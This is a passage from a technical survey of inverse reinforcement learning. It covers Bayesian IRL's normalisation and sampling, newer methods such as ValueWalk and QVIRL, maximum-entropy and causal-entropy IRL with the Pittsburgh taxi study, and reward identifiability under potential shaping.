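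$$P(R \mid \text{data}) \;\propto\; \exp\Big(\beta \sum_i Q^*(s_i,a_i;R)\Big)\, P(R).$$

But the denominator adds up exp(βQ*) over the available actions, so it depends on R and does not cancel.

Suppose an observer adds 0.1 to the reward of every state. With γ = 0.9, every Q-value rises by 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1. The differences between actions stay the same, so no action becomes more likely. But with ten observed actions and β = 1, the exponent rises by 10 and the score grows by a factor of about 22,000. The formula therefore gives higher scores to rewards that are high everywhere. Dividing each action's exponential by the sum over all actions corrects this, because the added constant multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same number.

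In the ten episodes, the uncorrected score is the exponential of 10R(start) + 81R(A) + 9R(B), which rises with both R(A) and R(B). If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, a reward of 1 everywhere scores highest, which again shows no preference for A. The posterior mean still ranks A first, but with rewards of 0.99 for A and 0.89 for B. With the denominator restored, these become about 0.14 and −0.14.

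Hoegerman and Losey (2023), in *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, show how the omission can mislead a robot. They study a related model in which a person chooses among whole trajectories. Their robot has to learn whether to carry a cup horizontally or vertically, and the two candidate rewards are on different scales. Even the perfect horizontal demonstration scores −5 under the "horizontal" reward but −1.57 under the "vertical" one. A robot that ignores the denominator therefore infers the "vertical" reward from any demonstration, and does so more confidently as β rises. The paper proves that ignoring the denominator is safe when it is the same for every reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of features and the weight vector has length 1, this requires the feature totals of the possible trajectories to form a sphere around zero, which they rarely do in real tasks.

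For trajectories in continuous space, the denominator is an integral that is hard to compute, but for a handful of actions it is a short sum. Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, include the sum when they describe Ramachandran and Amir's model, and later work on the model generally does too. It is unclear from the 2007 paper whether its own experiments included the sum.

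### How long the walk takes

A random walk is useful only if it converges to the posterior in a reasonable time. Ramachandran and Amir prove that with a uniform prior and N states, PolicyWalk needs on the order of N² log(1/ε) steps to come within ε of the posterior, if R_max shrinks in proportion to 1/N. They say this is not a real restriction, because the observer can scale the rewards back up afterwards without changing the optimal policy.

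Small rewards make the likelihood less informative, and scaling the rewards up afterwards cannot restore the lost information. With 1,000 states, R_max is about 0.001. If γ is 0.9, the Q-values of two actions in the same state can then differ by at most 0.018. If β is 1, a demonstrator with the strongest possible preference picks the better of two actions only 50.4% of the time. If A and B are two of those 1,000 states, the ten episodes raise the probability that A is better from 50% to about 51%, compared with 99.8% without the limit on rewards.

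The observer could make up for this by raising β to 1,000, so that β times the reward is what it was before. But that breaks the proof. It relies on a lemma by Applegate and Kannan for distributions whose logarithm is nearly concave, roughly meaning that they have a single peak and no deep dips. The number of steps in the lemma grows with e^(2b), where b measures the departure from concavity. For k observed actions, Ramachandran and Amir's argument gives

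$$b = \frac{2\beta k R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

The proof uses N for both the number of states and the number of observations, so k here is 1,000. At β = 1, b is 20 and the factor is e⁴⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁷. The phrase "on the order of" leaves this factor out. At β = 1,000, b is 20,000, and in general the bound becomes exponential in the number of states. The theorem's guarantee of fast sampling relies on the posterior being almost flat. PolicyWalk may still work well on informative data, but the proof gives no reason to expect it.

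### From a distribution to a policy

A machine needs one policy to act on, but the posterior covers many rewards with different optimal policies. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the best policy for the mean reward also has the highest expected value over the posterior. This is because a fixed policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards, so its expected value over the posterior equals its value under the mean reward.

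Suppose the posterior gives a 70% chance that Alice doesn't care about the view and a 30% chance that w is 2. The mean of w is then 0.6, which is above 0.38, so the car should take the coast road. The coast road's expected value is −0.68, against −1.06 for the motorway. A car that acted only on the more likely hypothesis would take the motorway.

The theorem is stated for every way of combining losses across states, but the proof only works for adding them up. If the observer cares about the worst loss in any state, it also matters which losses occur together, and the mean reward doesn't contain that information.

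Choi and Kim object to the mean for another reason. In their example, five states are in a row, with a reward of 1 at the right-hand end and 0.1 at the left. One action usually moves right, and the other jumps back to the left-hand end. The demonstrator correctly moves right in every state. Yet the best policy for the posterior mean jumps back in the leftmost state, and with a uniform prior it does so in the leftmost two. This is consistent with the theorem, because a few observations leave many rewards plausible, including some under which the demonstrator was wrong, so the policy that minimises expected loss can differ from the demonstrator's.

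They recommend the most probable reward instead, which gives the right policy in this example. Their other evidence is mixed. When they used the true Gaussian prior in larger gridworlds, the most probable reward had more accurate weights and gave a better policy than the mean in all four problem sizes where they could compare the two. With a uniform prior, its weights were less accurate than the mean's in all four sizes, and its policy was worse in one.

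Ramachandran and Amir state that when the demonstrator is optimal and the observer knows its whole policy, Ng and Russell's linear programme returns the peak of the posterior under a Laplace prior. They omit the proof, and only one of the programme's two terms clearly matches the posterior. The term with λ penalises the sum of the rewards' absolute values, as does the logarithm of the Laplace prior. The other term, the margin over the second-best action, doesn't appear in the posterior as printed. With λ at 0.5, for example, the programme gives Alice's motorway a reward of −1 because this widens the margin. In the printed posterior, a negative reward there would lower the prior without raising the score of anything she does.

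With the denominator restored, the likelihood again depends on the other actions, but each further increase in the margin counts for less, whereas in Ng and Russell's linear programme every increase counts the same. Choi and Kim show that Ng and Russell's algorithm for sampled trajectories can be derived from a posterior with a uniform prior and a different likelihood, which depends on how far the demonstrator's value falls short of the best possible. Ng and Russell's approach therefore fits within Bayesian IRL, but not as neatly within the Boltzmann-rational model.

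### The 2007 experiments

Ramachandran and Amir compared PolicyWalk with Ng and Russell's method on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, drawing the true rewards from a Gaussian distribution. Neither of their two kinds of demonstrator was Boltzmann-rational. One learned by Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method, and stopped shortly before it reached the optimal policy. The other planned slightly fewer steps ahead than the problem called for.

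With a uniform prior, the Bayesian method estimated the rewards substantially more accurately and produced substantially better policies for both demonstrators. In a 16-state problem, samples from the posterior closely resembled the set of randomly drawn rewards that led to the same behaviour.

The policy result is more convincing than the reward result, which is scored by distance from Gaussian rewards. That score favours a mean near the middle of the allowed range over Ng and Russell's programme, which tends to push rewards to the edges, as it did for Alice. The experiments also compare a method that allows for mistakes with one that doesn't, using demonstrators who make them. They show that some allowance for error helps, but not that the exponential form is the right one. The paper doesn't report the value of β.

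### Faster and larger

PolicyWalk's main cost is planning, since it needs optimal Q-values for every reward it considers. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn the calculation round. Their algorithm, ValueWalk, proposes a set of Q-values and works out which reward they imply:

$$R(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a').$$

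This takes one line of arithmetic per state-action pair and no planning. The solution to the ten episodes above also found the gap in Q-values first and then divided it by 9. ValueWalk computes the likelihood from the Q-values and the prior from the reward they imply, correcting for the change of variables. It samples with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which follows the slope of the posterior to reach distant but plausible points instead of taking small random steps.

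Successive points on a random walk resemble each other, so Bajgar and colleagues measured the seconds needed for each independent sample's worth of information:

| Grid | ValueWalk | PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Original PolicyWalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 (9 states) | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 6×6 (36 states) | 0.71 | 4.18 | 9.00 |
| 12×12 (144 states) | 0.77 | 18.44 | 246.43 |

With 144 states, ValueWalk was 320 times as fast as PolicyWalk. Better steps account for a factor of 13, and the reversed calculation for a further factor of 24. On the smallest grid, the two methods gave matching posteriors. The demonstrator there headed for a corner where the episode ended, and the posteriors included two explanations, either that the corner was rewarding or that everywhere else was unpleasant. A single best guess would have left one of them out.

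ValueWalk also handles continuous states, such as the position and speed of a simulated moon lander. On three control tasks, it matched the demonstrator's performance with fewer demonstrations than AVRIL, an approximate method that Chan and van der Schaar published in 2021. However, ValueWalk took 2 to 19 hours, while AVRIL took 1 to 5 minutes.

Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, aim for AVRIL's speed without its main shortcut of using a single estimate of the Q-values. Their method, QVIRL, assumes that the posterior over Q-values is roughly Gaussian and, instead of using random walks, adjusts the means and correlations until they fit the demonstrations and the prior. The equation above then turns this distribution over Q-values into one over rewards.

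QVIRL was tested on 100 random 8×8 grids with five short demonstrations each, using ValueWalk as the reference. A 90% interval should contain the true reward 90% of the time. QVIRL's intervals contained it in 90% of states and ValueWalk's in 89%, but AVRIL's in only 52%. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best policy 100, QVIRL's policy for the mean reward scored 71, ValueWalk's 75 and AVRIL's −22. QVIRL is also the first Bayesian IRL method to learn from raw pixels. From 20 demonstrations of the video game Pong, it scored 19.7, close to the 20.0 of IQ-Learn, a strong imitation method that gives no measure of its uncertainty. On Space Invaders, QVIRL scored 701 and IQ-Learn 740.

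### Choosing what to observe

The observer can also use the posterior to choose which demonstration would be most useful to see next. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025), the observer chooses the state from which the demonstrator starts. For each state, the posterior gives the probability that the learner's current choice is right, nearly right or clearly wrong. The observer picks the starting state whose demonstration should most reduce the uncertainty about these classifications.

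In one test grid, the new method found an optimal policy within ten demonstrations in all 16 runs. An alternative rule, which requests a demonstration wherever the demonstrator's next action is hardest to predict, failed completely. The grid contained a jail cell that nobody could leave, so all actions there were equally good and the demonstrator chose at random. The rule therefore kept selecting the jail, where demonstrations gave no useful information.

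The method comes with a guarantee for noisy demonstrators, the first in active IRL. The aim is a policy that, with probability at least 1 − δ, falls short of the best by less than ε. As long as no policy meets this standard, some state exists where one more observation is expected to bring at least a fixed amount of information. The initial uncertainty is finite, so the process must end. With |S| states and |A| actions, the expected number of demonstrations is at most

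$$\frac{4\ln 3\;|S|^2\,|A|^3\,(|A|-1)^4}{\delta\,\big(1-e^{-\beta(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}\big)^2}.$$

For 100 states, four actions, γ = 0.9, β = 4, and ε and δ both 0.1, the bound is about 1.5 trillion. In a random 10×10 grid with β = 4, a version of the method that gives more weight to frequently visited states met the standard after about 50 observed actions. The formula is more useful for showing how the amount of data needed depends on β. As β approaches zero, the bound grows without limit, because a demonstrator who acts at random reveals nothing about the reward.

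### Posteriors for language models

*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) applies Bayesian IRL to language models. It treats each reply as a single action and compares the replies of a model trained to be less toxic with those of the original model. The probability that the trained model's reply has the higher reward follows the Boltzmann formula with two options and a fixed β. Training the original model again with the mean inferred reward reduced toxicity about as much as training it with the true reward.

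They also report that the posterior narrows with each batch of data and treat this as evidence that ambiguity is shrinking. But with a Gaussian prior and this likelihood, the posterior narrows even if a coin toss decides which reply counts as better. A narrow posterior means that few rewards fit the data under the model. If the model is wrong, the posterior can be narrow around the wrong reward.

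None of these newer methods estimates β from the demonstrations. In most of the simulations, the observer used the same β that generated the behaviour. Bajgar and colleagues also tested QVIRL with deliberately wrong values, using 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations. With few demonstrations, QVIRL predicted the best actions most accurately when it assumed a noisier demonstrator than the real one. With more demonstrations, the correct value mattered more, though a slight underestimate still did less harm than an overestimate.

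## Maximum-entropy IRL: matching average features and assuming nothing more

Maximum-entropy IRL gives a probability to each whole path, whereas Bayesian IRL gives one to each of the demonstrator's choices. On a road map, the maximum-entropy method can learn as much from the averages of a few path features as from the full log of paths. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) introduced the method and used it to predict taxi drivers' routes.

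Maximum-entropy IRL matches the demonstrator's feature expectations, as Abbeel and Ng's algorithm does. Many policies can produce the same feature averages, and Abbeel and Ng gave no rule for choosing between them. Ziebart and colleagues choose the distribution over paths that has the highest entropy among those matching the averages.

### The most random match

Suppose Alice can take three roads to work, each twenty minutes long and free of jams. The inland road has no sea view, the harbour road has ten minutes of it and the cliff road has twenty. The observer sees only a dashboard, which shows an average of 14 minutes of sea view per trip.

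Alice might take the inland road on 30% of mornings and the cliff road on 70%, which has an entropy of 0.88 bits. She might also take the harbour road on 60% and the cliff road on 40%, which has an entropy of 0.97 bits. Of all the patterns that fit the average, the one with the highest entropy, 1.41 bits, has 15.4% of trips on the inland road, 29.2% on the harbour road and 55.4% on the cliff road. The first two patterns each assume that Alice never takes one of the roads, and nothing on the dashboard justifies that assumption.

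The general solution takes one step of calculus. Let f_ζ be the feature totals along a path ζ, and let f̃ be their observed average. The problem is

$$\max_P \; -\sum_\zeta P(\zeta)\log P(\zeta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_\zeta P(\zeta)\, f_\zeta = \tilde f, \quad \sum_\zeta P(\zeta) = 1.$$

The standard technique attaches a multiplier to each constraint, here θ for the features and λ for the total probability, and sets the derivative for each path to zero:

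$$-\log P(\zeta) - 1 + \theta\cdot f_\zeta + \lambda = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad P(\zeta) = \frac{\exp(\theta\cdot f_\zeta)}{Z(\theta)}.$$

Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ·f_ζ) over all paths ζ, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the reward is a weighted sum of features with weights θ, then θ·f_ζ is the total reward of the path. Paths with equal rewards are therefore equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a path's probability by e. For Alice, θ is 0.64 per ten minutes of view, so each extra ten minutes of view makes a road 1.9 times as likely.

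The model has no separate β. If Alice chose more erratically, θ would be smaller, so the weights measure her preferences relative to her randomness. When there is only one decision, the method gives the same result as the best fit of the Boltzmann-rational model. For the ten episodes with nine trips to A, both give an R(A) − R(B) of about 0.24.

Another argument for high entropy doesn't depend on Alice being random. Suppose the observer assigns a probability to each road every morning and receives a penalty of −log₂ of the probability given to the road she takes. The maximum-entropy prediction then has an average penalty of 1.41 bits per trip, whatever pattern she follows, as long as her trips average 14 minutes. A prediction of 30% inland and 70% cliff has a lower average penalty if it is right, but the penalty is infinite if she ever takes the harbour road. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010),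 in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, prove that a more general version of the method has the smallest worst-case penalty of this kind.

The formula also doesn't require drivers to choose at random. In *Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Pitombeira-Neto, Santos and colleagues (2021) assume that every driver takes the best route, but that part of the reward depends on features the observer can't see. They show that maximum-entropy IRL is a special case of this model, much as Rawat and Rust found for economists' models of choice.

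### Learning the weights

The same weights also maximise the likelihood of the observed paths. Averaged over trips, the log-likelihood and its gradient are

$$L(\theta) = \theta\cdot\tilde f - \log Z(\theta), \qquad \nabla L(\theta) = \tilde f - \sum_\zeta P(\zeta\mid\theta)\, f_\zeta.$$

The gradient is the observed feature average minus the predicted one. At θ = 0, Alice's three roads are equally likely and the model predicts 10 minutes of view, 4 fewer than observed. The prediction rises to 12.6 minutes at θ = 0.4 and to 14 at θ = 0.64, where the gradient is zero.

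On a road map, L has no merely local maxima where such a climb could get stuck. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues point out in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control* that fitting the Boltzmann-rational model can get stuck in this way.

But if Alice took the cliff road every morning, no finite θ would match her average of 20 minutes, and the weight would grow without limit. A penalty on large weights prevents this. The 2008 paper links the size of the penalty to the uncertainty in each average, so a feature measured on only a few trips has less influence. The number of trips needed for accurate averages grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.

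### The backward and forward passes

Alice has three paths, but a city has too many to list, so Ziebart and colleagues compute the predicted features with two passes over the map. Suppose the harbour and cliff roads start with the same turning. Alice first chooses between the inland road and the coast. If she takes the coast, she then chooses between harbour and cliff at a fork.

The backward pass starts at work. It gives every place s a number Z(s), the sum of exp(reward) over all paths from s to the destination. Z is 1 at work, and everywhere else

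$$Z(s) = \sum_a e^{r(s,a)}\, Z(s'_a),$$

where r(s, a) is the reward for taking road a from s and s′_a is the place where that road leads. With θ at 0.64, the harbour road contributes 1.9 and the cliff road 3.6, so Z is 5.5 at the fork. The inland road contributes 1, so Z is 6.5 at home. Each road's share of Z is the probability that Alice takes it. She heads for the coast with probability 5.5/6.5, or 85%, and at the fork she picks the cliff road with probability 3.6/5.5, or 65%.

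The forward pass starts with one trip at home and divides it among the roads in these proportions. That puts 0.554 of a trip on the cliff road, which has 20 minutes of view, and 0.292 on the harbour road, which has 10, so the predicted average is 14 minutes. The observer then adjusts θ and runs both passes again. The amount of computation grows with the size of the map and the length of the longest path, even though the number of paths can grow exponentially.

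### When averages are enough

For N trips between home and work, the log-likelihood is N(θ·f̃ − log Z(θ)). The trips enter only through f̃, so the average feature vector is a sufficient statistic for the weights. An observer would learn nothing more about θ from a month of perfect satellite logs than from the dashboard. Maximum-entropy IRL is therefore the first of the three standard methods that can use one kind of aggregate data without losing information about θ.

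The result requires the reward to be linear in the features and every action to have a deterministic outcome. The observer must also know three things that the averages don't contain.

The first is the map, because Z includes the paths that Alice didn't take. If the observer's map leaves out the harbour road, the same 14 minutes give a θ of 0.42 instead of 0.64.

The observer also needs the start and destination of each trip, since they determine which paths were available. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a driver who covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. The weights must make the model predict the same totals over trips with the same starts and destinations, so the monthly totals and a list of those endpoints are enough to fit them.

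Finally, someone has to choose the right features before discarding the trajectories. Suppose Alice dislikes traffic lights and the cliff road has the fewest. If the features leave out traffic lights, the method will overestimate how much she likes the sea.

Once the observer has learned the weights from trips with known destinations, they can also use the model to infer unknown destinations. A destination becomes more probable if the route so far is an efficient way to reach it. In tests on 1,881 taxi trips, the predicted destination was off by an average of 6.7 km after a tenth of the trip and 3.3 km after nine tenths.

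A sufficient statistic for θ can still hide evidence that the model is wrong. If Alice takes the harbour road on 60% of mornings and the cliff road on the rest, the dashboard again shows 14 minutes and the observer again gets 0.64. The model predicts that she takes the inland road about one morning in six or seven, but she never does. The observer would soon discover this from a full log, but could not discover it from the dashboard.

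More flexible rewards also need more data. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the likelihood approach works with non-linear rewards, such as a neural network, although the original argument from matching averages no longer applies. A few feature averages are then not enough, because the likelihood depends on how often the demonstrator took each action in each state. These counts are still aggregate data, and an observer can use a whole population's visit totals as features.

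### Label bias

The Boltzmann-rational model behind Bayesian IRL assigns probabilities to actions one at a time. Ziebart and colleagues object to this with a small map that has three equally good paths from A to B. At A, the driver either takes path 3 or heads for a fork where paths 1 and 2 separate. The maximum-entropy model gives each path a probability of one third. The Boltzmann-rational model gives path 3 a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each, because the two actions at A are equally good. Its probabilities change for the return trip, although the roads are the same.

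Researchers call this label bias, a term from the analysis of text. A path loses probability at every fork it passes, because it competes only with the alternatives at that fork, so the path with the highest reward may not be the most likely. If path 1 has a reward 0.3 higher than the others and β is 1, the Boltzmann-rational model assigns it a probability of 33% and path 3 43%. The maximum-entropy model assigns path 1 40% and the others 30% each.

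The bias also affects the inferred rewards. If a driver uses the three paths equally often, an observer who assumes the Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1 will conclude that the rewards of paths 1 and 2 are each 0.69 higher than that of path 3.

Counting whole paths makes the maximum-entropy model's predictions depend on how finely the map divides the roads. Suppose one of two equally good roads splits into 99 side streets just before the destination. The maximum-entropy model predicts that 99% of drivers will take that road, while the Boltzmann-rational model predicts that half will. Most drivers would probably think of the side streets as one route, so here the Boltzmann-rational model seems closer to the truth. Which model is better in other cases depends on how people choose.

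### The Pittsburgh taxi study

Ziebart and colleagues compared the two models on data from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh. GPS trackers recorded over 100,000 miles and more than 3,000 hours of driving in 12 weeks. The map had over 300,000 road segments and 900,000 possible moves between them. The reward was a weighted sum of 22 features describing road type, speed, number of lanes and turns, with the same weights for all 25 drivers.

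The trackers took a reading every 6 to 10 seconds, and the readings did not always fall on a road. The researchers therefore cleaned the data with a particle filter, which simulates many possible vehicles on the road network and concentrates on those that best fit the readings. They then split the record into about 13,000 trips wherever a taxi had stopped for long enough, though a stop at a long red light can look much like a stop to let a passenger out. They discarded the roughly 30% of trips that were too short, were too noisy or went round in circles. They used a fifth of the rest to learn the weights and kept 7,403 trips for testing.

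Given the start and destination of each test trip, the models had to predict the route:

| Model | Average share of distance predicted correctly | Trips with at least 90% of distance correct | Average log-probability of the true route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Boltzmann-rational, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
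| Boltzmann-rational, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The maximum-margin method looks for weights that make the demonstrated routes score better than all others by a clear margin, and it gives no probabilities. The two Boltzmann-rational rows use the same learned weights, but one predicts the most probable route and the other predicts the route with the lowest total cost, which avoids some of the label bias.

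The maximum-entropy model was significantly better on every measure, but its lead over the Boltzmann-rational model in predicting routes was only one to three percentage points. Learning any weights made more difference than choosing between these two models. The gap in log-probability was more substantial, and it matters for uses such as warning a driver about a jam on a road they will probably take.

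Ziebart and colleagues later added traffic reports, the time of day and a separate feature for each road segment. The share of distance predicted correctly rose to 82.6%, and the share of trips with at least 90% correct rose to 61.0%. However, they also used 80% of the trips for learning instead of 20%, so the new features may not explain all of the improvement.

The study provides little evidence of how well the method handles noisy records. The 2008 paper gives noisy data as a reason for using probabilities, but the particle filter had removed most of the noise from the records before the learning began, and the researchers had discarded the worst trips. The remaining randomness was mainly in the drivers' choices.

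### A gamble that almost never pays

On a road map, a driver who turns left ends up on the left-hand road. For actions with random outcomes, the 2008 paper multiplies each path's weight by the probabilities of its transitions:

$$P(\zeta) \approx \frac{\exp(\theta\cdot f_\zeta)}{Z(\theta)} \prod_t P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

The probability of an action is then the total for all paths that start with it.

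Suppose the demonstrator can take a safe payment of 5 or a gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.01 and nothing otherwise. The only feature is money, with a weight of 1. The gamble is worth 0.1 on average, so hardly anyone should take it. But the formula gives the safe option a weight of e⁵, or 148.4, the winning gamble 0.01 × e¹⁰, or 220.3, and the losing gamble 0.99. Under the formula, the demonstrator therefore gambles about 60% of the time.

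Ziebart and colleagues explained the problem in 2010. In effect, the older model treats the demonstrator as able to choose the outcome of a random event, with a penalty of −log p for an outcome of probability p. Here the penalty is 4.6, which reduces the prize to 5.4, still more than the safe 5. Under the model, over 99% of gambles win.

Changing the weight on money doesn't solve this, because with any weight the formula predicts that the demonstrator will gamble at least 17% of the time. No weight can therefore fit someone who takes the safe payment a thousand times in a row.

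The formula comes from imagining that the environment draws the outcome of every possible action in advance. Given the draw, nothing is random and the earlier formula applies. Averaging over all the draws is usually too hard, so the 2008 paper assumes that Z is the same for each. But in the gamble, Z is about 22,175 if the draw is a win and 149 if it is a loss. With a proper average, the demonstrator would gamble only 1.7% of the time. Even that figure assumes that the demonstrator can see the draw and gambles 99% of the time when the gamble is going to win.

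The approximation causes much less error when the possible outcomes have similar values. In Alice's original commute, with w at 0.5 and a one-in-five chance of a jam, the 2008 formula predicts that she takes the coast road 54% of the time, and the Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1 predicts 55%.

Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the formula without the thought experiment. They show that, of all the path distributions that match the features, the formula gives the one closest to the environment's own randomness. But that distribution can still give the gamble different odds from the environment's, and no demonstrator can change those odds.

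They also found that the published passes compute the gradient only approximately, which the original researchers confirmed. In the gamble, the average payment under the formula itself is 7.97, which is more than any policy could earn. The published forward pass uses the true odds and gives 2.07. Snoswell and colleagues developed an exact algorithm that learned better rewards in their experiments, but it computes the same formula more accurately, so it overestimates the appeal of gambles just as much.

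### Maximum causal entropy

The 2010 paper solves the problem by changing which entropy to maximise. The entropy of a whole path includes the randomness of the environment as well as that of the demonstrator's choices. Causal entropy counts only the choices, each given what the demonstrator knows at the time:

$$H = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[-\sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

The observer looks for the policy with the highest causal entropy among those that match the observed feature expectations. The transition probabilities are now fixed, so the solution can't change the odds. With multipliers θ for the features, as before, the policy has to maximise

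$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(\theta\cdot\phi(s_t,a_t) - \log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\big)\Big].$$

This is an ordinary planning problem with a bonus for unpredictable choices, and the solution works backwards from the last step. There, each action has a value Q(a), and the policy has to maximise the sum of π(a)(Q(a) − log π(a)). The same calculus as for the three roads makes π(a) proportional to exp Q(a), and the maximum is log Σ exp Q(a). That number is the value of reaching this state, so the step before can treat it as a future reward. Repeating the argument gives the soft Bellman equations:

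$$Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a) = \theta\cdot\phi(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^{\text{soft}}(s'),$$

$$V^{\text{soft}}(s) = \log\sum_a \exp Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a), \qquad \pi(a\mid s) = \exp\big(Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a) - V^{\text{soft}}(s)\big).$$

Replacing the log of the sum with a maximum would turn the first two lines into the standard equations for Q* and V*. "Soft" refers to the use of the log of the sum, which is close to the maximum when one action is far better than the rest.

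The first equation fixes this by averaging the value of the next state over its true probabilities. For the gamble, this gives 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 0, or 0.1. The 2008 formula averages the exponentials and then takes the logarithm, which gives log(0.01 × e¹⁰ + 0.99), or 5.4, because the exponential makes the rare win outweigh everything else. With the gamble correctly valued at 0.1 and the safe option at 5, the demonstrator gambles with probability 1/(1 + e⁴·⁹), or about 0.7%.

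When outcomes are certain, there is only one next state to average over, so the order no longer matters. The causal model is then identical to the 2008 model, as *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also notes, and avoids label bias in the same way. In the example with three equal paths, the fork has a soft value of log 2 because two good paths leave it. The odds of heading for the fork are therefore 2 to 1, and each path has probability one third. The Boltzmann-rational model uses only the value of the best path, so a second good path does not make the fork more likely.

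Learning works much as before. The observer solves the soft Bellman equations backwards, runs the resulting policy forwards with the true transition probabilities, and adjusts θ by the observed minus the predicted features.

In one test, Ziebart and colleagues simulated three agents chasing and avoiding one another on a 4×4 grid, where an attempted move could fail up to 80% of the time. They trained the causal model and the older approach on five sequences of 40 steps, then used each to predict the actions in a sixth. The causal model consistently predicted better across six versions of the game. The simulated agents planned optimally but looked a random number of steps ahead, so neither model described them exactly.

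The causal model also works for demonstrators who see only part of the state. In another simulation, a mechanic repaired cars without knowing which parts had failed, and the model learned how the mechanic weighed the customer's costs, the profit and the time. With less than a tenth of the data, it beat a method that counted past actions. However, the observer knew which test results the mechanic had seen.

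In 2022, Gleave and Toyer described maximum causal entropy as the most popular form of IRL, and researchers continue to extend it. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026), for example, applies it to large crowds whose members affect one another. But two well-known methods for large problems, guided cost learning and adversarial IRL, do without a model of the environment by assuming that outcomes are certain. Using them where outcomes depend on chance may reintroduce the error that maximum causal entropy removed.

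### Luck in the averages

Random outcomes also weaken the claim that averages are enough, because an observed average depends on chance as well as on the demonstrator's choices.

Suppose someone faces the gamble ten times, takes the safe payment nine times and gambles once. The same choices give different weights on money depending on whether that one gamble wins. If it wins, the average payment is 5.5. No policy has an expected payment above 5, so the prediction can never match the observation, and the weight grows without limit. If it loses, the average is 4.5, and matching it gives a weight of 0.44.

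Gleave and Toyer show that the problem arises because matching averages is equivalent to maximising the likelihood only if the outcomes in the data occur exactly as often as their probabilities imply. A large data set comes close to meeting this condition, but it has to be very large if an outcome is as rare as one in a hundred. The 2008 paper suggests replacing the observed averages with improved estimates from running the learned policy, though the likelihood may then have several peaks.

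An observer who knows which choices were made can avoid the problem by averaging over the possible outcomes of each choice. Nine safe payments and one gamble then have an expected average of 4.51, which gives a weight of 0.45 whether or not the gamble won.

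## What stays ambiguous even with complete and accurate data

An observer with an error-free log of unlimited length can learn Alice's policy in every state she visits, because the log records how often she takes each action there. But many rewards can lead to the same policy, and the observer can't tell them apart by logging more. A reward is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it under the assumed model. With trajectories from a single environment, none of the three standard models makes an unrestricted reward fully identifiable.

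*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes what remains ambiguous under each model and proves that anything computed from the data leaves at least the same ambiguity. Journey times, monthly averages and traffic counts are all computed from trajectories, so they can't resolve an ambiguity that remains with complete trajectories.

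### Potential shaping

Suppose Alice can drive straight to work or stop at a café on the way. The discount factor is 0.9, and two observers propose different rewards for the three possible stretches:

| | Home to café | Café to work | Home to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| First observer | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second observer | −8 | 10 | 0 |

The first observer thinks Alice likes the coffee, while the second thinks she hates driving to the café but loves driving from there to work. Stopping is worth 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 under the first reward and −8 + 0.9 × 10 = 1 under the second, and driving straight to work is worth 0 under both. The observers therefore make the same prediction for any given β. If β is 1, they both predict that she stops on 73% of mornings.

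The second reward is the first one after potential shaping. Shaping assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(state) to the reward for each transition. Here Φ is −10 at the café and 0 elsewhere. Along a trajectory, shaping adds each state's potential on arrival and subtracts it on departure, and discounting makes the two cancel, leaving only −Φ(starting state). The returns of all trajectories from the same start therefore change by the same amount, so the differences in expected return between policies stay the same. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping preserves the optimal policies whatever the transition probabilities are.

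### Redistribution and scale

Another ambiguity arises if the reward can depend on the state an action leads to. The demonstrator chooses before knowing the outcome, so only the average reward over the possible next states affects the choice. Moving reward from one possible next state to another, called S′-redistribution, doesn't change the demonstrator's behavior if the average stays the same.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this ambiguity with a slippery grid. An agent that tries to move right lands directly to the right, above right or below right, each with probability one third. One reward function might give 1 for all three outcomes. Another might give −1 for landing directly to the right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. If both give the negatives of these values for the corresponding moves to the left, and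 0 for straight moves up or down, they lead to the same behaviour. But on a dry grid, where the agent always lands where it aims, the first function rewards moving right and the second rewards moving left.

As in Bayesian IRL, the scale of the reward is open as well when the observer doesn't know β.

### What each behavioural model leaves open

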